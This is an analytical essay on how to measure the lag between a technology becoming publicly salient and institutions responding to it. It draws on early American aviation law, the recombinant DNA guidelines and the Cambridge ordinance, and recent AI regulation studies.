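# How long institutions take to respond once a technology becomes publicly salient

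## What the response lag is and why it is measured

A technology's response lag is the time between the date it becomes publicly salient and the date an institution responds in a specified way. A technology is publicly salient when a large part of the public, and not only specialists, is paying attention to it. The response might be a legislature holding a hearing, a rule coming into force, or an agency having enough inspectors to enforce the rule. These lags run from days to decades. Much of that variation is real, but some of it arises because people choose different start and end dates, and the history of American aviation shows how large this effect can be.

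Orville and Wilbur Wright first flew in December 1903. The United States set up federal regulation of civil flying more than 22 years later, when President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. For the first few of those years, however, many people doubted that the Wrights had flown at all. Air & Space Magazine's *The Airplane Changed Our Idea of the World* quotes the New York Herald, which wrote in 1906 that the brothers were "either fliers or liars". The doubt ended on 8 August 1908, when Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans in France. His flights made headlines around the world over the following weeks, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The Act came 17 years and nine months after that first public flight in France.

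The lag is far shorter if the count starts when aviation became a political problem. The archivist Charles Downs describes the sequence in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. In September 1925 the Navy airship Shenandoah crashed in violent weather, and General Billy Mitchell publicly blamed the administration's neglect of aviation. Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which began hearing its 99 witnesses that month. The Senate passed a bill in December, the House passed its own in April, and Coolidge signed the compromise in May 1926, about eight months after the crash. The crash was a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda.

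The crash sped up the last stage of work that others had already partly done, so eight months would be a poor guide to how fast Congress can act when it starts from nothing. Several aviation bills had already failed, some of them after passing the Senate. William MacCracken, the Chicago lawyer who drafted much of the House bill, had sat on the American Bar Association's committee on aeronautical law since 1920. The Kelly Act of 1925, which subsidised private airmail carriers, had just brought large investors into the business, and Downs thinks that this alone made some federal regulation inevitable.

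Connecticut had acted long before. *Airborne Pioneers*, by DeLuca, dates the first reliably documented aeroplane flight in the state to 2 July 1910, and Levy reports an estimated crowd of 50,000 in the *Shoreline Times*. On 8 June 1911 the governor signed an act to register aircraft and license their operators, which DeLuca calls the world's first aviation law.

| Counting from | To | Time elapsed |
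|---|---|---|
| First flight, December 1903 | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 22 years 5 months |
| First public flight by Wilbur Wright, August 1908 | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 17 years 9 months |
| Loss of the Shenandoah, September 1925 | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | about 8 months |
| First documented flight in Connecticut, July 1910 | Connecticut's aviation law, June 1911 | 11 months |

These figures are all correct. They differ because invention, salience, harm and response are separate events, and because the lag depends on the jurisdiction as well as the technology. An invention can go unnoticed for years. People may also admire a technology without demanding rules for it. In 1908, for example, a reporter for Le Figaro cried "I've seen them!" but did not call for pilot licences. Harm may come before the public is paying attention or long afterwards, and with some technologies it is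 too gradual to date. Under the definition above, the federal response lag in aviation is the second figure in the table, at least if the response is a statute.

### The legal vocabulary

A binding rule is one that carries a legal penalty. It may be a statute, which a legislature passes; a regulation, which a government agency writes under a power granted by statute; or an order, which an official or a court addresses to particular parties. An agency can usually amend its regulations without a new vote in the legislature, but it cannot exceed the power the statute gives it, so legislators often set the purpose and the powers and leave the technical detail to the agency.

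In the Air Commerce Act, for example, Congress instructed the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents, among other things. MacCracken took office in August 1926 as head of the department's new Aeronautics Branch, a forerunner of today's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and issued the first regulations on 31 December. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*, pilots of aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce needed a licence, as did the aircraft and the mechanics who repaired them, and failure to apply carried a $500 fine. The Branch later moved the application deadline from 1 March 1927 to 1 May, and anyone who applied in time could carry on as before until 1 July while the application was pending. A commercial pilot who met the deadline could therefore fly lawfully without a federal licence for thirteen months after Coolidge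 signed the Act. Dating the licensing rule by his signature would put the change in what pilots had to do more than a year too early.

Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and voluntary commitments that carry no legal penalty of their own. Early rules on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, show how soft law differs from binding law. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 for the researchers it funded. In February 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance that governed the research within city limits, regardless of who funded it. The guidelines came eight months earlier but did not cover laboratories without NIH funding.

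Existing authority is a legal power that was created for an earlier purpose but that an institution can apply to a new technology immediately. For example, a court can hear a negligence claim over a plane crash without an aviation statute. Existing authority is easy to overlook when counting new laws, so a long wait for a new law can seem much more alarming than it is.

Finally, an institution has capacity when it has the staff, money, skill and powers to enforce. The Aeronautics Branch acquired these piecemeal. It hired its first inspector, Ralph Lockwood, on 6 December 1926, and he inspected an aircraft the next day, before there were any federal regulations to inspect it against. According to the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Inspector*, the Branch hired 15 inspectors in the year to June 1927 and hoped to have 50 a year later. By fiscal 1929 it had nine district or regional offices.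 Lockwood had by then left for an aircraft manufacturer, so an institution can also lose capacity. In Connecticut, the Secretary of State enforced the 1911 law at first, and the Commissioner of Motor Vehicles later took over. The state set up a separate aviation department only in 1927. Whether Connecticut had the capacity to regulate flying in 1911 depends on how much one expects of an office created for other work.

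A single technology has several response lags, all of which start when it becomes publicly salient. The recognition lag ends with the first formal notice by an official body, such as a hearing or a report. The rule lag ends on the day a binding rule first applies, and the capacity lag ends on the day an institution can enforce it.

### Cultural lag, the dilemma of control and the pacing problem

In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn argued that a society's material culture, such as its machines and factories, tends to change first, and that the customs and laws adapted to the old conditions change later. He called the interval a cultural lag and regarded it as a period of maladjustment. His main example was industrial injury in the United States. He judged that by some point between 1850 and 1870, railways and factories were injuring enough workers to warrant compensation laws.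 Most of the industrial states did not have such laws until about 1915, a lag of around half a century. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so ignorance of the remedy does not explain the delay.

Ogburn found the end of this lag fairly easy to date and the beginning hard, because no statistic shows when a law becomes necessary. The notion of cultural lag remained popular into the 1950s, but *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked it as subjective. The criticism is fair, and it applies mainly to the start date, because saying when a law should have come is a judgment about policy. Counting from the start of public attention avoids that judgment, but the resulting number cannot show by itself that a response was late.

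David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, was concerned more with how much control governments have over a technology than with how long they take to respond. His dilemma of control, published in 1980, holds that while a technology is young, a government could still change its course but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, industries, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's ways around it, which include keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that can be corrected later.

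*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares Collingridge's dilemma with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. It concludes that the tension is real but that experience refutes the extreme version, in which adequate control is impossible. New technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms that regulators know how to handle, as when a new industrial process emits an old pollutant. Control has been harder where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people behave in response, or where the technology is a diffuse and poorly defined capability. An entrenched industry can also shorten the lag if it wants regulation, and American aviation departs from Collingridge's pattern in this way. Commercial interests had gathered around the aeroplane by 1925, as he would have predicted, but they were asking for regulation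 because they did not believe that the industry could prosper without safety standards.

The third idea, the pacing problem, is that technology moves faster than the institutions that regulate it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and others argue that technology is accelerating while legislatures are gridlocked, agencies take ever longer to write regulations and courts remain slow, which leaves some technologies under obsolete rules and others under none. The idea is still in common use. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents it alongside Collingridge's dilemma as one of the difficulties of regulating AI. The claim may well be right, but it compares speeds and does not give a duration, so someone who accepts it in full still does not know whether to expect a rule in one year or in ten.

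### Jasanoff's objection, and what is left to measure

Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar of law and science, thinks it is misleading to picture law as running after technology. In *Making Order*, Jasanoff (2007) traces the "law lag" story back to Ogburn and offers a reason for its persistence. Judges have to justify their rulings from precedent, so they present new ideas as old ones, while scientists win prizes and patents for novelty. The law therefore looks more passive than it is. Her example is *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a living organism could be patented. The Chief Justice wrote that judges could no more stop scientific enquiry than King Canute could command the tides, but Jasanoff points out that the ruling in effect created a new kind of commodity and opened the way for the investment that followed. Her alternative is "co-production", in which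 law and science shape each other from the start. The University of Oxford's abstract for the 2025–26 Clarendon Law Lectures also says that treating law as a follower "profoundly misrepresents" its relationship with technology.

The aviation case gives her argument considerable support. Federal airmail subsidies helped create the industry that Congress then regulated, and some congressmen opposed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, arguing that it took away landowners' existing rights in the air above their property. Aeroplanes were already subject to law well before the Act, but the federal government had no system for licensing pilots and aircraft.

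The response lag can still be measured if Jasanoff is right. In 1925 a pilot could fly goods between states without a federal licence, and by the end of 1927 this was illegal. The time that change took is a fact about institutions, however they and the technology influenced each other. But the lag does not show that no law applied during that time. Nor does it prove that institutions failed, since waiting can be useful for gathering information. Anyone comparing cases should also record what existing authority covered each technology on the first day, because two technologies can have identical rule lags but very different amounts of law applying to them in the meantime.

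### Who needs the estimate

An estimate of the response lag is most awkward for a developer of frontier AI, the most capable systems in existence, because the developer may know about a capability before anyone outside the company does. Suppose the capability will be in wide use in twelve months, and the binding rule it calls for usually takes eighteen months from the time the public takes notice. Even if the developer disclosed the capability today and the public noticed at once, the rule would come six months late. The developer then has to ask what existing authority and soft law could do in the time available, and has a strong reason to disclose the next such capability earlier.

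A legislature needs an estimate of the lag to plan its calendar. Ogburn observed that most American state legislatures in his day met only every two years, which was enough on its own to slow the spread of a new law. A committee that expects the public to notice a technology next year can hold hearings and draft legislation now, much as the Bar Association's lawyers worked on aviation for years before the Shenandoah crashed. An agency needs the estimate mostly to plan recruitment. The Aeronautics Branch had 15 inspectors when it wanted 50, and an agency that starts advertising posts on the day the statute passes should expect a similar shortage.

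A usable estimate of the lag starts with dating when each past technology became publicly salient and when institutions responded. These dates must come from primary documents and follow the same rules in every case, because a careless choice of start date can change the answer by a decade or more. The durations then give a range, which must account for technologies still waiting for a response. Because that range describes the past, it has to be adjusted for the technology in question, based on factors such as whether an agency already has power over it or whether the industry wants rules. The last step is to decide when to disclose, and to whom.

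## Choosing the start and end dates

The start of a response lag is harder to date than the end because public attention has no official start date. The same was true of Ogburn's cultural lag. Researchers infer the start date from news coverage, internet searches, opinion polls or legislative hearings. These records begin in different years, and each can be misleading.

### Four measures of salience

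News counts measure what editors chose to print, which follows public attention only loosely. For the United States, a convenient long series is a sample of the New York Times Index, the printed guide to the newspaper's stories. The sample was made by the Policy Agendas Project, a group of political scientists who classify government business by topic, and consists of the first entry on every odd-numbered page. It begins in 1946, according to the project's *New York Times Index Data Codebook* (2015). The newspaper and its Index have changed size, so a raw count can rise when attention has not. The project publishes weights to correct for this, but it sorts entries by broad policy area, which hides individual technologies. Counting the entries under a technology's own headings in the full Index is a better way to date its salience.

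A much larger source, described in GDELT Project's *The GDELT Story*, covers print, broadcast and web news in over 100 languages from 1 January 1979. According to GDELT Project's *Creating a Planetary Scale Open Dataset* (2018), the event records come in two versions, one starting in 1979 and the other in 2015, so a series that combines them needs checking at the point where they join. Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues extracted protest events from this kind of data in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, and they warn that the size of the dataset makes the counts seem valid when they may not be. Earlier users had complained that the data were noisy and thinly documented. It is safer to use the technology's share of all stories than the raw number, and to read a sample of the stories by hand.

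Search data are a more direct measure of public interest, because people choose what to search for. Google Trends, the free tool that publishes these data, starts in 2004, which is too late for recombinant DNA or the early web. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the number for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the results from 0 to 100, with 100 as the highest point in the date range the user chose. A month's score can therefore fall if the user extends the range to include a later, higher peak. If salience is defined as beginning when the index reaches 50, the start date could move every time interest hits a new high.

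Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, reviewed 360 studies and found that the large majority never tested whether their search terms measured the intended thing. They also list several technical traps:

- Google draws different samples on different days, and two samples for the same term can even trend in opposite directions. The problem is worst for terms that few people search for.
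- A zero may mean that nobody searched or that too few did to show.
- Changes to Google's systems in 2008, 2011, 2016 and 2022 make it risky to compare the years on either side.

The choice of search terms matters as much. People interested in the pandemic might have searched for "coronavirus", "covid" or "pandemic", so counting only one term could misdate their interest. Mellon, in *Internet search data and issue salience*, proposes checking search data against existing measures of salience. Carefully chosen terms passed this check for immigration, terrorism and the economy, but Hölzl and colleagues note that many plausible terms failed. Moon and Barlev (2026), in *Google search data for psychological scientists*, likewise warn that incautious users can easily rely on meaningless data.

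Since 1939 American pollsters have asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, and many scholars treat the answers as a measure of salience. In *On the Salience of Political Issues*, Wlezien (2003) objects that the question mixes how much an issue matters to people with how badly things are going. In a simple version of Wlezien's model, a person scores each issue by multiplying its importance by the gap between what they want and what they are getting, then names the issue with the highest score. Suppose someone gives a war an importance of 0.4 and a new technology 0.3, with a gap of 2 for both. The war scores 0.8 and the technology 0.6, so the person names the war. If peace cuts the war's gap to 1, its score drops to 0.4 and the person names the technology instead, although nothing about the technology has changed.

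The question in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* is a very poor measure of AI's salience. In September 2026 only 1% of respondents named the advancement of computers or technology, which would imply that AI was not yet salient. Yet in February 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" hardly helps, since Jennings and Wlezien found that British respondents gave very similar answers to both versions.

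Poll results also vary for reasons unrelated to opinion. YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* switched from a two-step question to a single list in June 2025. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* counts only exact word matches, so its percentages are lower than those from Gallup's broad categories. A question about the technology itself is better than any of these, but pollsters rarely ask one until the technology is well known.

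Hearings show when legislators took an interest. *Congressional Hearings* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) covers all US congressional hearings since 1946, including those of subcommittees and task forces. Its latest year is always incomplete, so an apparent fall in interest at the end of the series may not be real. For earlier cases, the *CIS US congressional committee hearings index* (Congressional Information Service, 1981) goes back to December 1833. A bigger problem is that a hearing is itself an official response, so using the first hearing as the start date makes the recognition lag zero by construction. Hearings are therefore suited to marking the end date, and can at most serve as a check on a start date taken from another source.

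### A threshold fixed in advance

With four imperfect measures and a free choice of search terms, a researcher can find a start date to suit almost any conclusion. The remedy is to write down the rule, the terms and the jurisdiction before looking up when anyone responded. The following rule would do:

Salience begins in the first of three consecutive months in which at least one in 500 stories in each of two general national newspapers is about the technology.

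A newspaper that prints 6,000 stories a month would need to run twelve about the technology to meet the threshold. The threshold is a judgement, so the researcher should repeat the count at half and double that level and give a range if the date moves by more than a few months. The three-month condition excludes technologies that attract only brief attention. Stories mainly about a proposed law or a hearing should not count, because the government's response could then create the attention that is supposed to precede it.

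Search data, available from 2004, can provide a check. The researcher compares the technology with a familiar, steady topic in the same Google Trends request and sees when searches for the technology overtake searches for the topic. For older cases in which nobody has counted news stories, a rougher method is to date salience from the first event that put the technology on front pages in several cities and that newspapers were still following three months later.

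The rule is meant to prevent the hindsight error of dating salience by the event that produced the law. Suppose the public becomes alarmed about a technology in months 0, 24 and 60, and the legislature acts in month 66. A historian who knows the ending will naturally start in month 60 and report a lag of six months. This omits the two earlier alarms, which led to nothing. It also omits technologies that never got a law, since they have no such event to count from. The resulting lags will be too short even if every date is accurate. The Shenandoah crash is a flawed start date for aviation for this reason, because several bills had failed before it. The time from a focusing event to a law is still worth recording as a separate measure. A fair test of any start date is whether someone at the time could have recorded it without knowing what came next.

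### The ladder of responses

An institution can respond in at least seven ways, and each has its own date.

| Response | Date to record |
|---|---|
| Official notice | First hearing, report or other formal notice about the technology |
| Soft law | Publication of the first guidelines, code or voluntary commitments |
| Use of existing authority | First order or ruling that applies an older power to the technology |
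| Enactment | Signature or final adoption of a new rule |
| Application | First day on which breaking the new rule carries a penalty |
| First enforcement | First penalty or corrective order under the new rule |
| Working capacity | First day on which the institution passes a stated test of staff, money, skill and powers |

Governments skip steps and take them out of order. A regulator may use an old power years before the legislature passes anything, and some technologies never get beyond guidelines. A law may also take effect in stages, so its application date depends on which obligation is meant. The EU's AI Act, as amended in 2026, applies generally from 2 August 2026, but its core requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*).

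Liu, who writes about AI in robots and other machines, considers the lag over when an institution opens a formal regulatory review, changes an enforceable obligation, or delivers material support to the people affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end it. The table above, by contrast, would classify a formal review only as official notice. Researchers can use either definition as long as they name the step that ended the lag. Liu also observes that an institution may respond quickly to the deployments it can see but be unable to see most of them. A test of working capacity should therefore measure what share of the activity the institution can observe, as well as how many inspectors it employs.

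### The three lags as formulas

Write S for the date of public salience, and N, R and C for the dates of the first official notice, the first binding rule and working capacity. The three lags are then:

- Recognition lag = N − S
- Rule lag = R − S
- Capacity lag = C − S

In American aviation, S is 8 August 1908 and R is the licence deadline of 1 May 1927, so the rule lag is nearly 18 years and nine months. An order under existing authority can also end the rule lag, so anyone reporting a lag should specify whether it ended with such an order or with a rule written for the technology.

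A 2026 study of AI regulation uses different dates. It starts at the announcement of a capability (T0), then marks the first formal recognition by a government (T1) and the first binding rule to take effect (T2). It calls the time from T0 to T1 the recognition lag and the time from T1 to T2 the response lag, so its "response lag" excludes the time before recognition. The study applied this scheme to six milestones, including language models, self-driving vehicles and protein prediction, in the United States, the EU, the UK and China.

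A lag measured from a technology's announcement is longer than one measured from public salience by the time the public takes to notice. If the technology is announced at T0, becomes salient d months later, and is covered by a rule at T2, the lag from salience to rule is T2 − T0 − d. For ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, d is small. For a protein-prediction system that only specialists follow, d could be years, and the public may never notice. The study's median lags are measured from announcement, so they don't belong in the same average as lags measured from salience.

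A lag can also be negative, when an official text covering the technology predates the start date. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT and 23 months before GPT-4, so the study records recognition lags of −19 and −23 months. However, the proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models, and legislators drafted a separate chapter for them after ChatGPT became popular. It is best to keep the negative figure and record beside it the date of the first official text that dealt specifically with the capability. Averaging negative and positive lags can produce a typical lag close to zero even when no actual case had a lag that short.

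### Whether attention brings regulation

Starting the clock at salience makes most sense if attention is related to the response. The same study tested this by combining news coverage from GDELT, search interest from Google Trends and a hand-coded list of regulatory events, for both AI and nuclear energy, from 2015 to 2025. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, regulatory events concerning AI rose from 0.15 to 1.00 a month. Searches peaked in the same period and coverage was at its most persistently favourable, so alarm does not seem to have been necessary for a response. A salience threshold should therefore count favourable stories as well as alarming ones.

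The study also tested whether journalists lead the public. Search interest predicted more positive coverage (p = 0.006, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a relationship about six times in a thousand), but coverage did not predict search interest (p = 0.905). Once the analysis included searches, the volume of news did not help predict regulation. This is consistent with news affecting policy through public attention. But news and searches were only moderately correlated (0.54 to 0.64, meaning that they shared roughly 30 to 40% of their variation), so neither is an adequate substitute for the other when dating salience.

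The tests did not settle the main question of whether attention predicts regulation or whether laws, coverage and new capabilities were all just rising together. This is hard to resolve because the rates above imply only about 14 regulatory events in the nearly eight years before ChatGPT, and then every series jumped at once. A single shared jump cannot show which series moved the others. Laws also take years to prepare, so some of the events after 2022 must have come from work that began earlier, as the AI Act did. Salience is still a sensible start date, but a measured lag between salience and an institution's response does not prove that one caused the other.

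### One technology, three lags

In a hypothetical case, a company announces a headset that stimulates the wearer's brain to improve concentration. The announcement is in month 0, and news coverage passes the threshold in month 4. A committee holds a hearing in month 10. In month 20, a driver wearing the headset has a seizure and kills two people. The legislature passes a law in month 28, and the law's safety standard binds manufacturers from month 34. The inspectorate reaches its planned strength in month 70.

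A newspaper could truthfully report that lawmakers acted within 8 months, counting from the crash to the vote. A lawyer advising manufacturers would say 30 months, from salience to the day the standard applied. A critic of the government could say it took 70 months from the announcement to get a working inspectorate. By the formulas above, the recognition lag is 6 months, the rule lag 30 and the capacity lag 66. The 8-month figure might help someone who expects an accident and knows a bill is already in draft, but it would badly mislead a company that is about to announce a similar device and wants to know when rules will arrive.

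### Checking a lag that someone else quotes

1. What starts the clock: invention, announcement, salience or a disaster? If it is a disaster, look for earlier periods of attention that came to nothing.
2. What stops it? "Regulated" may mean anything from a published code to a fully staffed inspectorate.
3. Do both dates belong to the same jurisdiction? Fame in one country and a law in another do not make a lag.
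4. Did the rule deal with this technology, or did an older and broader text happen to cover it?
5. What could courts and agencies already do under existing authority on the first day?
6. If the figure is an average, what happened to the cases still waiting? These are right-censored cases, in which the response had not come when observation ended, so that only a minimum lag is known. Leaving them out makes institutions look faster than they are.
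7. Who chose the search terms or the threshold, and did they choose before they knew the outcome?
8. How far does the figure move under another reasonable start date? If it moves by years, quote the range.
9. Does a primary document support each date? Secondary accounts often give the day a law passed as the day it took effect.

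## Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is a technique for putting genes from one species into the cells of another. A researcher cuts out a piece of DNA with an enzyme, joins it to a small loop of bacterial DNA and puts the loop into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene whenever it divides. Scientists first reported the technique in 1972, and they called for restrictions on it before most of the public had heard of it. The lag to the first national guidelines is between zero and three years, depending on the start date chosen.

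### From a phone call to national guidelines

In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to object to an experiment. Berg's group planned to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg postponed the next step, which was to put the product into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A year later, the argument had still not spread beyond molecular biologists, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH during most of the controversy.

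News of recombinant DNA began to spread in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a scientific meeting in New Hampshire. By one account, Herbert Boyer had promised his collaborator Stanley Cohen not to discuss their current work there. Boyer nevertheless told the audience about an enzyme that made it easy to splice DNA from different sources. Two researchers raised their concerns with the conference chairs that afternoon, and at the final session the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The journal Science published their letter in September.

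The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, which first met in April 1974 and presented its conclusions at a press conference on 18 July. Berg and ten colleagues published them as a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily stop experiments that could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. They also called for an international meeting and asked the NIH to appoint an advisory committee, which it did on 7 October.

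That meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people attended, nearly all of them molecular biologists. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the suspected hazard, and that a few experiments should wait. The precautions included physical containment, such as sealed cabinets, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter.

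The NIH committee first met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. (The *Chronology of Major Events Associated with Formulation of Policy on Recombinant DNA*, an official list from January 1976, dates this meeting to 26 February but also places it after the conference, which ended on the 27th.) After more than a year of drafting and a public meeting, the NIH issued its full Guidelines in June 1976, and the Federal Register printed them on 7 July.

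The Guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to levels of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, in which scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment had three levels. At the second level, only one bacterium in 100 million, on average, should survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

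### The dispute in Cambridge

In the same month, Harvard University's plan for a special containment laboratory caused a political fight in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing for 23 June 1976 (GBH, *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*, 2026). He told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople (MIT, *Hypothetical Risk*, film, 1976).

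On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The moratorium covered work at levels P3 and P4, and the council later extended it by four months. Meanwhile a board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, studied whether to allow the research. Talbot reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that none of them knew anything about the subject beforehand and that they heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

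Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the council wrote their proposals into law on 7 February 1977, after rejecting Vellucci's amendment for a complete ban. Cambridge Day calls the law the first local ordinance in the United States to regulate genetic experiments.

### The lag from three starting points

The table gives the time in months from each plausible start to each response. A minus sign means that the response came first.

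| Response | From the Gordon Conference, June 1973 | From the Berg letter, July 1974 | From the Cambridge hearing, June 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH advisory committee, October 1974 | 16 | 3 | −20 |
| Interim NIH rules, February 1975 | 20 | 7 | −16 |
| NIH Guidelines, June 1976 | 36 | 23 | 0 |
| Cambridge ordinance, February 1977 | 44 | 31 | 8 |

Only specialists were paying attention in 1973, so the first column shows how quickly scientists and the NIH acted on a danger scientists had identified, not how quickly they acted once the public was paying attention.

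Choosing between the other two columns is harder. The Berg letter got substantial press coverage, and reporters from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal went to Asilomar. But Science for the People, a group of scientists and activists who wanted public control of research, thought the wider public noticed later. Its *Dealing With Experts* says molecular biology first reached local front pages when towns began to argue about it. A count of newspaper stories could settle the question.

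Until someone makes that count, July 1974 is the better start date for the national response, because an observer could have recorded it at the time. June 1976 gives a lag of zero only because an NIH committee had already been working for 20 months. The Cambridge hearing is a good start date for Cambridge, where the council took about eight months to pass an ordinance.

The length of the lag also depends on the end date. The 23-month figure runs to the guidelines, which are soft law even when a funder insists on them. The first binding rule came after 31 months and applied in one city. The recognition lag is three months if measured to the NIH committee, but nine months if measured from the letter to the first congressional hearing listed in Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), which took place in April 1975. The biochemist Arthur Kornberg had told a Senate subcommittee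 about the coming social effects of molecular biology in 1968, before the technique existed.

### Whom the Guidelines covered

The Guidelines began as a condition of NIH funding, and the other main federal funders, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, soon adopted them. An agency could enforce them by withholding grants, but it could not fine anyone or close a laboratory. Companies that took no federal money had no grants to lose if they ignored the Guidelines, and the NIH had no statutory power over them.

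The NIH did not need a large inspectorate because it relied on universities' local biosafety committees, most of which already existed. The weakness of this arrangement became clear at Harvard, which reported an alleged breach by the biologist Charles Thomas only after a local resident had complained to the NIH. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that investigators concluded Thomas had essentially followed the Guidelines but had lacked NIH approval for the experiments.

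Unauthorised work could bring severe penalties. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters writes that the NIH penalised Cline's existing grants and restricted new ones for three years.

The government may have had the power all along to apply recombinant DNA rules to industry. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act allowed the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare to make enforceable regulations against the spread of communicable disease, and the Environmental Defense Fund proposed using it in 1976. The department's lawyers advised that this might exceed the secretary's authority. But *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman's memorandum for a House subcommittee, reports that the approach was legally workable and that many considered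 it an undesirable precedent. If Zimmerman is right, officials left industry outside the rules partly by choice.

Most companies complied voluntarily. The NIH added a section for them in January 1980, and by 1983, Talbot writes, 51 had registered their biosafety committees. Companies also submitted plans for large-scale production of insulin and other proteins for NIH approval. Voluntary compliance made the gap less dangerous than it looked, although a company could still have refused to cooperate.

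### Why Congress passed nothing

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts complained after Asilomar that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private". The Senate passed his bill for a study commission in May 1976, but the House never passed it. A rush of proposals followed, some of which would have licensed laboratories or halted the research altogether. Talbot counts 16 bills in 1977. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) also lists 16 measures, but across 1977 and 1978. Four subcommittees heard more than 100 witnesses. Two major bills, S. 1217 and H.R. 11192, got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

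According to Zimmerman, the relevant subcommittees, the White House, the NIH and most scientists agreed that the Guidelines were sound and should apply to everyone. They disagreed about who would be in charge. The House bill would have overridden local rules unless a town could show that it needed stricter ones. Harvard, which had just spent seven months under the Cambridge moratorium, badly wanted this clause. Environmental groups opposed it, and Kennedy defended the right of towns to set stricter rules.

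Universities lobbied hard. Harvard and two others formed a group called Friends of DNA, whose newsletter went to about 75 universities, and a committee chairman once asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill. Harvard withdrew its support for an earlier version when an amendment weakened the override clause. Some scientists opposed any legislation because they expected it to bring repression. Zimmerman attributes much of this opposition to ignorance of administrative law, though he was hardly neutral, since he was promoting the replacement bill. He also blames the administrative detail in the 1977 bills, which attracted so many amendments that the bills lost momentum.

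Meanwhile, the estimated risk was falling. In June 1977, a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it a pathogen. The NIH proposed looser Guidelines that September. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that the agency was weakening them without scientific criteria and had no programme to measure the danger. But it was harder to win support for a bill imposing the Guidelines on industry once the NIH itself thought them too strict.

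The fight over local powers delayed the bills, and during the delay the reason to hurry disappeared. Spivak and colleagues suggest two other possible causes. The benefits were becoming obvious, as scientists had produced human insulin in bacteria by 1978, and legislators may not have understood the science. The evidence for the dispute over local control is better, because it comes from accounts that Chira and Zimmerman wrote while the bills were still pending. Spivak and colleagues also found few federal controls after the arrival of in vitro fertilisation and cloning.

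Talbot wrote in 1983 that no national law yet made the Guidelines mandatory for industry, so the lag to a federal statute was by then at least nine years. Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns did make the Guidelines mandatory, and New York and Maryland passed their own laws. The National Library of Medicine's history is therefore wrong that none of the proposed state or local controls became law.

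### Loosening the rules, and regulating products

The NIH took 30 months to revise the Guidelines for the first time. The original text had no procedure for changing them, and Walters thinks this was a bigger problem than their initial strictness. The December 1978 revision lowered many containment levels, exempted the least worrying experiments and added a procedure for amending the Guidelines. After that, the NIH changed them about every three months.

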